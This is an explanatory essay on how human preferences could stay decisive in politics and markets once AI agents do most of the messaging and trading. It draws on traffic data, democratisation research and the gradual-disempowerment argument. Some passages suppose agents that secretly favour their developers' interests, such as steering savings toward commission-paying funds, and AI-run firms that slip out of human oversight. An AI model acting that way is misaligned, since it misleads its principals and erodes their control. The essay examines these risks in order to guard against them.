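# Keeping human political voice decisive when AI agents outnumber people in the economy

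## What AI agents do in the economy, and what makes human preferences decisive

Elections, public consultations, shops and labour markets rest on the assumption that participants are human and can be at least roughly counted. Each voter gets one ballot, and an official who receives ten thousand letters about a road scheme infers that about ten thousand people cared enough to write. AI agents make that assumption less reliable because they can write letters, open accounts, bargain and buy, and anyone who can pay for the computing can run a great many of them. The problem is how human preferences could still decide public and economic outcomes once agents send most of the messages and carry out most of the transactions. Any answer needs some idea of what agents do now and a definition of what it would mean for human preferences to decide an outcome.

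An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and can act on the world, for example by sending messages, buying things or signing contracts. Most agents today are a language model (a program trained to read and produce text) running in a loop. Software gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a payment card. The model writes the next step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the job is finished or someone stops it. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

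Suppose a woman whose dishwasher has broken tells her agent to have a new one fitted by Friday for under £700. The agent starts five copies of itself to search the shops, chooses a machine for £540 and pays with her card. It then hires a home-repairs firm's agent, which books a plumber for £100. The woman is the principal of the first agent and its copies. The second agent's principal is the repairs firm, and she is the firm's customer. Her agent did not become a principal by hiring the second agent, because it was buying for her with her money. The company that built her agent is not a principal either, although its design choices may well have affected which machine she got.

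### Five ways to count agents against people

How far agents outnumbered people in this example's kitchen depends entirely on the unit we count, if we fill in some invented but plausible numbers.

| Unit | The woman | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at the shop | 1 | 0 (her agent used hers) |
| Running copies | 1 person | 7 |
| Requests for web pages | 4 | 3,000 |
| Transactions carried out | 0 | 2 |
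| Value, by whose money it was | £640 | £0 |

The shop's customer list includes no agents. Agents outnumber her seven to one if we count running programs, and 750 to one if we count visitors to websites. They did all of the buying but spent no money of their own.

Institutions differ in which of these units they use. An election office counts registered voters, and its count is reliable as long as nobody can register twice. A comment inbox or a social network counts accounts, which are easy to open. On Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, a comparatively small number of people owned a very large number of accounts. Web servers count requests. In markets, influence depends on money, so even a million agents have no influence if they have no money.

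Most people probably picture running copies when they imagine machines outnumbering humans, but this count is the least well defined of the five. The woman's agent existed in six copies for perhaps ninety seconds and in one copy afterwards. Nobody counts running copies, and a figure for any given moment would mostly reflect how much computing capacity was switched on. Transactions pose a different difficulty because they multiply faster than the agents do. In the talk *AI + Democracy* (2025), Siddarth, who heads the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that gathers public views on AI, expects interactions between agents to grow far faster than the number of agents. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred.

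### What the traffic figures measure

Requests are the one unit with good public data. On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots (programs that send requests automatically) had overtaken people online for the first time. *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) and *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (Tech Times, 2026) both reported that bots made about 57% of the requests and people 43%. The live figure fluctuates, and Prince called the data "a bit messy".

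Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public dashboard, labels its bot figure as a share of requests for HTML pages, the files that hold a page's text and layout. Counting requests for files of every kind gives a quite different result. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 35.49% of all requests between July and September 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, so people still made about 65% of them.

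This is probably because a person's browser fetches pictures, fonts and scripts along with each page, while many bots fetch only the text. If one person opens a page with forty such extras and an agent fetches five pages without any, the agent makes five of the six page requests (83%) but only five of the 46 total requests (11%).

Bots are also not the same as AI agents, though Wheatley's headline equates the two. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents, bots surpass humans in traffic online, Cloudfare says*, the total includes traditional crawlers, search indexers and malware as well as agents. In *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, Belson (2025) reported page requests separately for these groups. AI bots made an average of 4.2% of page requests across 2025, and Google's crawler, which serves both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. Non-AI bots made half of all page requests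 at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than people.

That last figure weakens the claim of a historic first. If bots unrelated to AI had 50% in January 2025 and people were seven points behind, people had about 43%. Their share rose to 47% by December 2025, then fell back to about 43% in June 2026. The two series may not use exactly the same method, but the comparison supports Rynne Whitnah, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), who called the June figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

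The mix did change. According to Belson, page visits that an AI service makes because a user has just asked it something grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Their current share is unclear. TechnologyChecker puts such visits at 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, against nearly half for gathering training data. But the same page attributes 5.72% of requests from all verified bots in September to one user-driven agent, Anthropic's, even though all AI bots together make up only about a third of bot traffic. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the labels for crawling purpose probably miss some agents.

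Cloudflare's most recent statement, *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026), again attributes more than half of the traffic reaching its sites to automation and describes AI agents as the fastest-growing part. Some of the latest rise may be a measurement artefact. The bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September, with jumps the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated.

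The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of participants. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) repeats Prince's illustration that a person shopping for a camera might look at five sites, while an agent shopping for that person might look at 5,000. Tom's Hardware points out that people still lead in time spent on apps, streaming and feeds, which generate few page loads. A country's requests can also be far out of proportion to its population. Bots make 92.1% of the traffic from Gibraltar and 76.4% of the traffic from Singapore, which have a lot of data centres for their size.

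Cloudflare's chief financial officer, Thomas Seifert, told investors in August 2026 that non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years. He added that his forecasts have been wrong before. His company also sells the services that such traffic would require. If non-human traffic does grow that much, people would make about one request in a thousand, though Seifert noted that human traffic need not fall.

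### Agents at the checkout

Payments are a better guide to economic weight than page requests, and agents have only just begun making them. Nearly half of online shoppers consult AI before they buy, according to the headline of a July survey report from the trade publication PYMNTS, *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026). But Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that consumers were not yet handing agents control of payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Karan Katyal of the payments company Adyen judged in June that the industry had barely started on agentic commerce, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026).

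Sellers would struggle to say what percentage of their sales comes from AI agents. In the October survey behind PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* (2026), 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently trace an AI-driven visit to a completed purchase. Activity in machine-to-machine payment also doesn't show how much money changes hands. Tech Times reports that Cloudflare's customers answer more than a billion requests a day with the code for "Payment Required", but a crawler can pay or ignore the charge.

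In late 2026, agents and other bots make most page requests but only a minority of all requests, and they apparently make very few payments. The situation in the dishwasher example is not quite part of ordinary life yet.

### The channels of political voice

Political voice is a person's ability to affect collective decisions by voting, speaking, organising or using economic power. According to Siddarth, people exercise it by taking part in the structures of a democratic state and by buying and selling in markets where nobody dominates them.

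People influence the state by voting, where each person has one vote, and through speech and petitions, which show officials what people want and give them some idea of how many want it. They influence the market through purchases, where influence depends on money, and through ownership, where it usually depends on shares. They also influence both by working and paying taxes, because governments and employers need them to do so.

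Several of these involve refusal. Workers strike, customers boycott, taxpayers withhold taxes, conscripts desert, and clerks decline to process an order they think is unlawful. Being able to withhold something others need gives people leverage. How much leverage they have depends on the other party's alternatives. If a port can unload its ships without dockers, a dockers' strike has little effect, however many dockers there are.

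The channels can also substitute for one another. A migrant without a vote can still join a strike, and a pensioner without a job can vote. This gives people some protection when one channel weakens, but the protection depends on the other channels, which is a reason to worry about a technology that affects all of them in the same decade.

### A test for decisiveness

Human preferences are decisive over an outcome when changing them, with all else fixed, would change the outcome. Let f(h, m) be the outcome, where h is what people want and m is everything that does not itself depend on what they want, such as the law, the available technology and the design of the agents. Preferences are decisive if f(h′, m) differs from f(h, m) for some realistic change from h to h′. Actions that agents take on people's instructions are not part of m. They must be allowed to vary with h, because they are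 one of the ways preferences affect outcomes.

Economists use "decisive" in a stricter sense. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, a group is decisive between two options if society ranks the first above the second whenever every member of the group does, whatever everyone else wants. Kenneth Arrow used this idea in the 1950s to prove his impossibility theorem, which shows that under a few mild-looking conditions, a single person must be decisive between every pair of options.

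Suppose 100 citizens and 150 agents each have one vote, and a bill needs 126 votes to pass. If 80 agents vote for the bill and 70 against, it fails with the support of 40 citizens (120 votes) but passes with the support of 60 (140 votes). The citizens' preferences are decisive by the counterfactual test because changing them changes the result. But the citizens are not a decisive group in Arrow's sense, because the bill would fail if all 150 agents opposed it, even if every citizen supported it.

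The strict notion is of little use in ordinary politics because it applies only when the whole group agrees, and humanity agrees on little. The looser test also has a weakness, since the citizens in the assembly could change the result only because the agents happened to be divided. Decisiveness is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, which depends on how wide a range of agent behaviour would leave people able to change the result, and on how many questions.

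Two more qualifications seem necessary. The outcome has to move in the direction people want. A regulator who read the polls and did the opposite out of spite would pass the bare test, but nobody would call that voice. The test also doesn't cover how people form their preferences. A system that first persuaded people to want what it was already going to do would leave f unchanged, but it would still have taken something from them. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and the counterfactual definition does not settle the question.

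The Collective Intelligence Project has asked people in seventy countries what they think of relationships between humans and AI. Siddarth considers such surveys valuable for finding out where values conflict. But she notes that her organisation ran them voluntarily, and that they do little to constrain power because respondents seldom have leverage over the decisions their answers may inform.

### Three cases

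The first example is an administration, human or artificial, that governs kindly but that nobody can redirect. Its hospitals work and its citizens are content. If it follows a fixed idea of what is good for them, it will not act differently when they want something else, so their preferences are not decisive even though they are well treated.

A cleverer version of this administration monitors what people want and supplies it, so when their tastes shift from roads to railways, it builds railways. Their preferences are decisive on such small questions for as long as the administration chooses to follow them. But if people come to want a different administration, or want this one to stop monitoring them, nothing happens, because their preferences don't determine who decides. One can reasonably reply that contented people have lost little, and that plenty of elected governments serve their citizens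 worse. This is a strong point about welfare, but the citizens would still have no remedy if the administration stopped giving them what they want.

The second case is a woman whose agent makes 10,000 trades a year on her instructions to keep a third of her savings in bonds and avoid arms manufacturers. She makes none of the trades herself and never looks at them, but if she drops her objection to arms manufacturers, the next trades will differ. Her preferences are therefore decisive over her savings, and the agent has, if anything, increased her control over them, since she could not have made the trades by hand.

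That verdict depends on the agent doing what she asked. If it favoured funds that pay its developer a commission, her wishes would count for less wherever the developer had an interest, and the bias would be hard to spot among 10,000 ledger entries. Siddarth, who observes that people do not much enjoy participating, wants agents that are auditable "at a very achievable level of effort". Here it might be enough to change one instruction and then check a sample of the trades that follow.

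The remaining case is a parliament that approves every draft its AI systems write. It is formally sovereign, because no bill becomes law without its vote. But the approval record doesn't show whether it is decisive, because either of two situations could produce it. The drafting systems may have learned what members would reject and never propose it, much as human civil servants have long drafted bills to suit what ministers will accept. In that case, unanimous approval is a sign of the members' influence. Or the members may lack the time and knowledge to object, and would pass any draft they received.

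To tell them apart, one has to change something and observe the result. One test is whether drafts change in the direction a new majority promised after an election brings it to power. Another is whether a member who asks for the opposite policy gets back a workable bill. A third is whether anybody notices when someone slips a clause into a draft that contradicts the governing party's manifesto. A parliament that did badly on all three would have little more than formal sovereignty. Siddarth describes the general danger that nation states and markets carry on while "the important stuff is happening elsewhere".

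### How outnumbering could become a loss of voice

The example of the woman with the 10,000 trades shows that people can be outnumbered and still keep their voice. Human preferences would be just as decisive whether agents made 57% of page requests or a thousand times as many as people, provided the agents act for people and institutions keep counting people where they mean to. The numbers could start to matter in three ways.

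One way people could lose political influence is by losing economic leverage. If AI agents can do the work, and profits from that work can fund the state, those in charge have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt and less reason to respond to what people want. Even then, elections could continue on schedule. This is the core of the gradual disempowerment argument.

False counting can happen even where people keep all their leverage. It happens when an institution tries to measure human preferences but uses something easier to count, such as accounts, comments or signatures, which one person with many agents can produce in bulk. In the extreme case, the assembly of 100 citizens and 150 agents, the rules openly give agents votes. A consultation that mistakes 150 generated letters for letters from 150 residents has the same effect by accident.

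Delegation can be unfaithful even when the count is accurate. Every agent has a real principal and every principal has just one agent, but the agents lean towards what their developers, or whoever pays their developers, would like. The agents then misrepresent people's preferences, so the outcome doesn't reflect them, and those people may be the last to find out.

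## Whether political voice depends on being economically needed

The fear that people could lose political influence by losing economic leverage rests on a particular view of why governments listen to them. The argument runs as follows:

1. States extended political rights partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. Capable AI would remove that need.
3. Formal rights erode when the people who hold them have nothing to withhold.
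4. Human political voice would therefore weaken, even if elections continued.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about erosion. It is also the hardest claim to test, because no democracy has ever been able to do without most of its population.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish explicit control, meaning deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, from implicit alignment. Implicit alignment means that a system that runs on human labour and thought tends to serve the interests of the people who supply them, whether or not anyone demands it.

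Passengers who dislike a city's bus service can vote out the council that runs it, which is explicit control. But the council also needs several hundred drivers who are healthy, can read a timetable and can afford to live near the depot. That need gives it a reason to care about clinics, schools and rents even if no driver ever votes, which is implicit alignment. If the buses start driving themselves, the council loses that reason, even though the drivers can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

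Implicit alignment differs from political voice, because being needed gives people a voice only when they can threaten to stop working. A council may keep its drivers healthy without ever asking them where the buses should go, like the kindly administration that nobody can redirect.

### Why rulers shared power

The sociologist Charles Tilly, on whom Kulveit and colleagues draw, argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for resources. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) describes the bargain over revenue. A ruler wants taxes and loans, but merchants can move their business abroad or hide it, and they have little reason to cooperate with a ruler who may later break his promises. Accepting an assembly that can hold him to account makes his promises believable, so he can raise more money.

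Rulers struck a similar bargain over soldiers. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, reports that most universal suffrage laws in Europe date from around major wars, and that leaders could raise big armies more easily when they gave conscripts political rights. Von Knebel adds that industrial employers came to depend on educated workers, but he doubts how much this influenced them, because schooling took decades to pay off and any one factory owner would have seen little of the gain.

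Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue instead that elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. Suppose the poor can organise a revolt this year but may not be able to in five years. The elite could offer them cheap bread, but everyone knows the elite can withdraw it once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote changes who will set future taxes, which commits the elite to redistribution in a way that a handout cannot.

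The timing of some reforms fits the theory that fear of revolution leads governments to adopt democratic reforms. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested the theory more systematically on European countries between 1820 and 1938. Nobody can measure how frightened a government was, so they used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a stand-in. They found strong support for the theory, and some evidence that war also triggered reform. But a revolution in a neighbouring country can also spread ideas and raise hopes, so fear need not explain the whole pattern.

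Britain's Reform Act of 1832 shows that the causes of reform can be hard to separate. Aidt and Franck found that political violence affected the general election of 1831, without which reform would probably have failed. But when Members of Parliament voted on the bill itself, they were influenced by orderly demonstrations, meetings and petitions.

Von Knebel thinks fear of revolt was unlikely to have been the driving force behind democratization. His main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, but that is evidence about guns, and an unarmed crowd can still bring a city to a halt. He also restricts his review to transitions that rulers led or assisted, which leaves out successful revolutions. For Europe before 1938, Aidt and Jensen's evidence seems stronger.

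Other explanations of political voice give ordinary people's leverage little part. Von Knebel describes the political scientist Carles Boix's argument that the rich resist poor voters less as incomes become more equal and capital becomes easier to move abroad, because they then have less to fear from them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions an old view that elections are a way for factions of the elite to share power. If that view is right, elections could continue after the public is no longer economically needed, as long as the factions still have conflicting interests. Carvalho worries that AI could give the elite a common interest and leave it with no further use for elections.

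Being economically needed has never been enough to secure a political voice. Plantation economies depended on enslaved workers, who had no political rights, and women worked and paid taxes for generations before they could vote. Being needed gives people political leverage only where they can collectively refuse to cooperate and survive doing so.

People can also have political leverage without being economically needed, because they can revolt even if nobody employs them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite fears the crowd's capacity for revolt, and an unemployed crowd might have more of that capacity than one with jobs to lose. If AI took over all other work but left the police and army human, it would therefore end the bargain over taxes but leave the fear of revolution in place. The argument for a general loss of leverage depends on AI changing coercion as well as production.

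### What AI would have to replace

Kulveit and colleagues examine three things that people supply to the state: tax revenue, staff for the security forces, and the judgement through which law operates.

The state's economic need for its people is easiest to measure in taxes. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI systems did most of the work, the state would draw increasing revenue from their profits and have less reason to develop a skilled and productive population.

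Carvalho is less sure that the state would receive the money. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the factory sells cars, and the family spends the proceeds on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, which generates corporate, income, payroll and consumption tax. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its house, no sale takes place, so there is nothing to tax. Whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that a rich state could ignore its citizens, Carvalho fears that the state would be too poor to help them. He expects governments to strike deals with the AI industry for revenue. The state would then depend on that industry, which would gain leverage that citizens had held. Dorrell warns that the state could come to answer to a narrower set of corporate interests.

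According to Kulveit and colleagues, security forces restrain a government in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the communities it recruits from, its troops may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a state break up a protest before it forms. Some of this has begun. For example, Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and that these purchases reduce the unrest.

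Von Knebel thinks rulers may again have reason to appease the public if autonomous weapons spread to groups outside the state, although a world with that many cheap killer drones would have other problems. He also expects drones to reduce armies' reliance on people well before they replace soldiers altogether.

Law is a less familiar case. Officials, judges and police officers interpret rules as they apply them, and their discretion softens the harshest ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems drafted, interpreted and enforced the law, that discretion would shrink and the law might grow too complex for people to use without an AI's help. But an AI could also explain the law to people who can't afford a lawyer. Which effect would be larger probably depends on whose instructions the AI follows.

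People can lose leverage even if some jobs remain, but partial automation does not reduce everyone's leverage equally. If machines do every task in a port except one, the few people who can do that task could close the port. Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. If the economy behaved like that, good wages would be a poor sign that workers' leverage was safe.

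People can also use leverage while they have it to keep some for later. In 2024, striking American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. According to Dorrell, they did not get the ban but won protection against the introduction of fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters had won limits on the use of AI in scripts the year before. Both groups were able to strike these bargains because employers still needed them.

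### Whether rights outlast the pressure that won them

The claim that states extended rights under pressure is in tension with the claim that rights erode once the pressure has gone. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote was worth having because it would outlast the threat of revolt. If elites could have taken it back once that threat passed, it would have been no better than a promise of cheap bread, and protesters would have had no reason to go home.

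Under this theory, the vote can survive quiet periods because nobody expects them to last forever. The threat of revolt may return, and a government that abolished elections in a calm year might provoke the revolt that granting the vote had prevented. Permanent automation of both work and policing would be different, and the history of the franchise offers little guidance about it.

We therefore can't infer what democracy needs to survive from how it arose. People might keep the vote without industrial workers even if those workers were essential to winning it. Testing this requires looking at countries whose governments stopped needing their citizens for something important.

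### Governments that live on oil

The closest example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its citizens. Wiens and colleagues distinguish two reasons this might favour dictatorship. Rulers who do not tax citizens face weaker demands for a say in return, and they can use the oil money to buy supporters and pay police. Researchers call this pattern the political resource curse.

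Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, questioned whether the resource curse exists. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries over a few decades, so some lasting feature of the oil states, such as a history of weak institutions, could have produced both the dependence on oil and the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many of their tests pointed to a slight "resource blessing".

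Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected on two grounds. First, Haber and Menaldo had charted 53 resource-reliant countries and counted only eight in which more resource income went with less democracy. That count does not show whether oil states democratised as much as other countries in the late twentieth century, when many countries became more democratic. Between 1940 and 1980 the two groups democratised at almost the same rate, but after 1980 countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate when the threshold for counting as a producer was higher.

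Andersen and Ross also object that a curse that works through government revenue should appear only after governments nationalised the oil industry in the 1970s, which is when it does appear. No country produced a significant amount of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit in poorer countries. According to one study they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

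This is good evidence for the mechanism, though Andersen and Ross concede they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one of their models, a large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. They believe both figures are too low because the model mixes dictatorships with democracies.

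For AI, it matters a great deal whether resource dependence only keeps autocracies from democratising or also undermines existing democracies. Wiens and colleagues separated these effects using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Their model estimates the chance that a country is a democracy in a given year, and allows resource dependence to affect countries that were autocracies the year before differently from those that were democracies. Dependence made autocracies less likely to democratise but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States all had accountable institutions before they found their largest oil reserves, and their citizens could watch what governments did with the money.

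Swenson and Schmoll studied Guyana, which struck oil much more recently, as a country where the resource curse should appear if it appears anywhere. Guyana's democracy has weakened, as the curse would predict, but they attribute this to winner-take-all elections and deep ethnic division, and conclude that oil was not the driver.

This evidence suggests that leverage over government revenue helps people win democracy but does much less to help them keep it. The finding on survival is not conclusive, because the data include only 72 collapses of democracy, and presumably few of those were in oil-rich countries. But it is evidence against the simple claim that formal rights decay once a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

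It is less comforting over a long period, because democracies sometimes collapse for other reasons. Let *a* be the yearly chance that a democracy collapses and *b* the yearly chance that an autocracy democratises. If both stay constant, a country will be a democracy for a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time in the long run. With invented values of 1% for *a* and 2% for *b*, that is 67%. Halving *b*, roughly the gap that Andersen and Ross found for oil producers, lowers it to 50%. Dividing *b* by five, their gap for the larger producers, lowers it to 29%. The yearly chance of collapse is the same in all three cases, but autocracy lasts longer on average after each collapse. Leverage may therefore matter most for restoring democracy after it has collapsed.

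Comparing AI with oil could either understate or overstate the risk to democracy. Oil money replaced people as taxpayers but in hardly any other role. Norway's government still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and clerks, so the country's survival as a democracy doesn't show what would happen if machines did those jobs too. But the worst oil states were already autocracies when the money came in, whereas much of the income from AI will go to countries with long-established elections and courts.

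### Retired people

Pensioners are the best everyday evidence against the leverage argument, because tens of millions of them have kept their political voice after they stopped being needed as workers. Most do no paid work, pay little tax on wages and will never be called up to fight. Yet in many democracies they vote at higher rates than the young, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions.

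Pensioners keep their political voice partly because they still have some economic power. Many own houses and savings, and all of them pay tax on what they buy. Their connection to people who work matters more. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, a policy essay on life after full automation, observes that present institutions often treat being out of work as a temporary state before or after a working life. Workers put up with paying for pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old. A class of people who had never worked would have no such tie to a class that supported them but never expected to join them.

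Pensioners' right to vote may depend on other people's economic leverage, because a government that took that right away would face opposition from their working children. The example of pensioners therefore disproves the claim that every voter must be economically useful to count, but it leaves open whether some large part of the electorate must be.

The example of pensioners weakens one of Kulveit and colleagues' points about redistribution. They argue that if the state took over the distribution of AI-generated wealth, people would lose their economic leverage over the state and the state would gain leverage over them. Pensioners already depend on the state for much of their income, yet they are assertive voters. Dependence seems to silence people only when a government can cut one person's payments without cutting everybody's, or when it no longer fears losing the next election.

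### How quickly democracy might decay

Von Knebel, Carvalho and Leicht all think full automation would endanger democracy, but they reach that conclusion by different methods and expect different outcomes.

Von Knebel sorts the research into explanations of why democracies arose and why they lasted, then asks what automation would do to each. He lists three advantages that helped democracies last: stronger economies, success in war, and better handling of information. He considers the last the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central authority process the volumes of data that Soviet planners could not. These advantages help democracies compete with other states, and a democracy could lose them even if its citizens kept all their leverage at home. Citizens' leverage does matter in his two main routes to autocracy. In one, rising inequality makes redistribution more costly to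 elites just as they stop needing workers. In the other, automated forces free rulers from relying on mass armies and make repression easier. He warns that modern democracy is too young to provide many cases.

Carvalho's essay deliberately explores a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention. He argues that employers and workers, and even feudal lords and peasants, needed each other. Once this dependence ends, he expects elites to have no reason to pay for public schools, pensions or a universal basic income. In his worst case, they withdraw into estates run by robots and leave everyone else to die.

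Von Knebel doubts that elites would stop paying for basic services. He thinks they might fund them to secure their own position, as rulers do in the Gulf states, and that such autocracies could be the most stable kind because people would support them. The danger would be harder to notice in this future than in the one Carvalho describes, where no one could miss it, because many people might be fairly content.

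Leicht does not expect full automation soon, but if it came, he expects that institutions would hold for some years out of habit and shared values. Then the few people who still mattered economically would stop identifying with everyone else, and support would shrink through repeated cutbacks. By the time the damage was clear, most people would be unable to reverse it. He rejects both the view that rights are a "thin veneer" over raw power and the view that human generosity will provide for everyone once there is plenty.

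Leicht cites the American government's cuts to foreign aid as evidence that people can't rely on generosity even when it is cheap. The aid was small relative to the country's wealth and by many accounts did a lot of good. But the people who lost it had never had a vote in the United States. The cuts show how a rich country may treat people with neither votes nor leverage, without showing that votes alone would fail to protect its own citizens.

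The remedies differ accordingly. Carvalho proposes stricter competition policy, and choosing some legislators by lot from the whole population to make it harder for a narrow elite to capture the legislature. He accepts that the legislature would lose some expertise, but thinks this will matter less once AI can supply it. But a chamber of randomly chosen citizens would have no more leverage than the public it was drawn from, so a government able to ignore voters could ignore the chamber too. Leicht would rather prevent the loss of leverage, by slowing automation where it outruns institutions and trying to keep most people able to contribute something of value.

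If people's political voice did weaken while elections continued, turnout figures and changes of government might not reveal it. Kulveit and colleagues think real legislatures could gradually become like the parliament that approves every AI-written draft. The most informative cases would be those where most voters and the companies that supply the state's revenue want different things, because when they agree, the result is the same whichever of them the government listens to.

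## Consumer choice when AI agents do the buying and selling

People steer companies as well as governments, and they steer companies mostly by spending money. Economists use the term consumer sovereignty for the idea that spending decides what an economy produces. If more people buy oat milk, its makers earn more and other firms start making it, without anyone petitioning an official. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. The two figures are linked because most people get the money they spend mainly from work.

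People sometimes deliberately express political views through what they buy, such as by paying extra for coffee from a cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think that, as with elections, the unintended influence of purchases matters more. For example, people who buy coffee on the way to work keep farmers, hauliers and baristas busy.

Spending is a flawed form of voice because it weights people by their wealth. Suppose 90 households in a town each have £10 a month for leisure and want a swimming pool, while ten have £200 each and want a marina. The ten control £2,000 of the £2,900, or 69%, so a developer builds the marina. In a referendum, the pool would win by 90 votes to 10. Human preferences decide the outcome either way, but a different group gets what it wants. If automation moved income from wages to profits, fewer people would have most of the influence over what gets produced, even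 if all the money still belonged to humans.

### Why counting transactions misleads

Suppose a woman orders a bicycle, and her order sets off 50 trades between AI agents. The manufacturer's agent buys tyres, the tyre maker's agent buys rubber, and a haulier's agent buys fuel and insurance. Agents made 50 of the 51 transactions, or 98%, but none of those 50 would have happened if she had chosen to buy a piano instead.

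Economists call her £400 final demand, meaning spending on goods for use or investment rather than for further production. The 50 trades might add up to £1,500, but that total counts the same rubber several times, including when the plantation sells it and again when the tyre maker sells the tyre. The final price already includes the cost of the rubber.

It would also not matter if her own agent had placed the order, as in the dishwasher example. Spending counts as human-directed here if it would change when people wanted something else.

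### Spending that no person directs

Human demand could lose its central role in the economy if a large share of final spending came from somewhere other than households. For example, an AI-run firm that sells computing power might have no staff to pay, so it could keep its profits and spend them on land, chips and power stations bought from other AI-run firms. Investment is part of final demand, so this spending would compete with households' spending for the same land and electricity. As long as such firms keep expanding, they can sell to one another without having to sell anything to people.

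In an illustrative economy, AI-directed spending starts at 30% of final demand and grows by 10% a year, while human-directed spending starts at 70% and grows by 2%. The two are equal after t years, when 30 × 1.10ᵗ = 70 × 1.02ᵗ, so t = ln(70/30) ÷ ln(1.10/1.02), or about 11 years.

| Year | Human-directed | AI-directed | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 11 | 87 | 86 | 50% |
| 20 | 104 | 202 | 34% |
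| 30 | 127 | 523 | 20% |

The starting figure is deliberately high. Households already account for about 70% of American GDP, so AI would have to direct nearly all business investment and government purchases to reach 30%. If AI started at 5% instead, the crossing would take 39 years. If it started at 30% but grew by only 5% a year, the crossing would take 29 years.

Human-directed spending never falls in this example and is 81% higher after 30 years, so people might feel that things were going well. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep their wealth, perhaps through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but lose influence over the economy's direction. They warn that healthy growth figures could hide the change.

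In a scenario called absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still looks rich. This could happen if AI-run firms outbid people for things whose supply can't grow quickly, such as land and energy. If their prices rose by 5% a year while human spending rose by 2%, the same share of people's budgets would buy 44% less of them after 20 years. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains for goods that only humans need.

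The second of these dangers seems weaker than the first. Companies can profit from selling left-handed scissors to a small minority of customers, and a fifth of an enormous economy is a large market. But companies can't make more land for a minority that has been outbid for it.

### Whether owning the firms is enough

All the firms in this example could have human shareholders, who can vote out a board, demand dividends, or sell their shares and spend the proceeds. On this view, the reinvested profits are the shareholders' savings, and the AI manages them on the shareholders' behalf, like the agent that made 10,000 trades a year on one woman's instructions.

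Kulveit and colleagues reply that people can own firms without directing what they do. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers, so a firm that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. The decisions would also be too numerous and complex for people to check. A shareholder can't easily tell, for example, whether a particular power station serves anyone's wishes.

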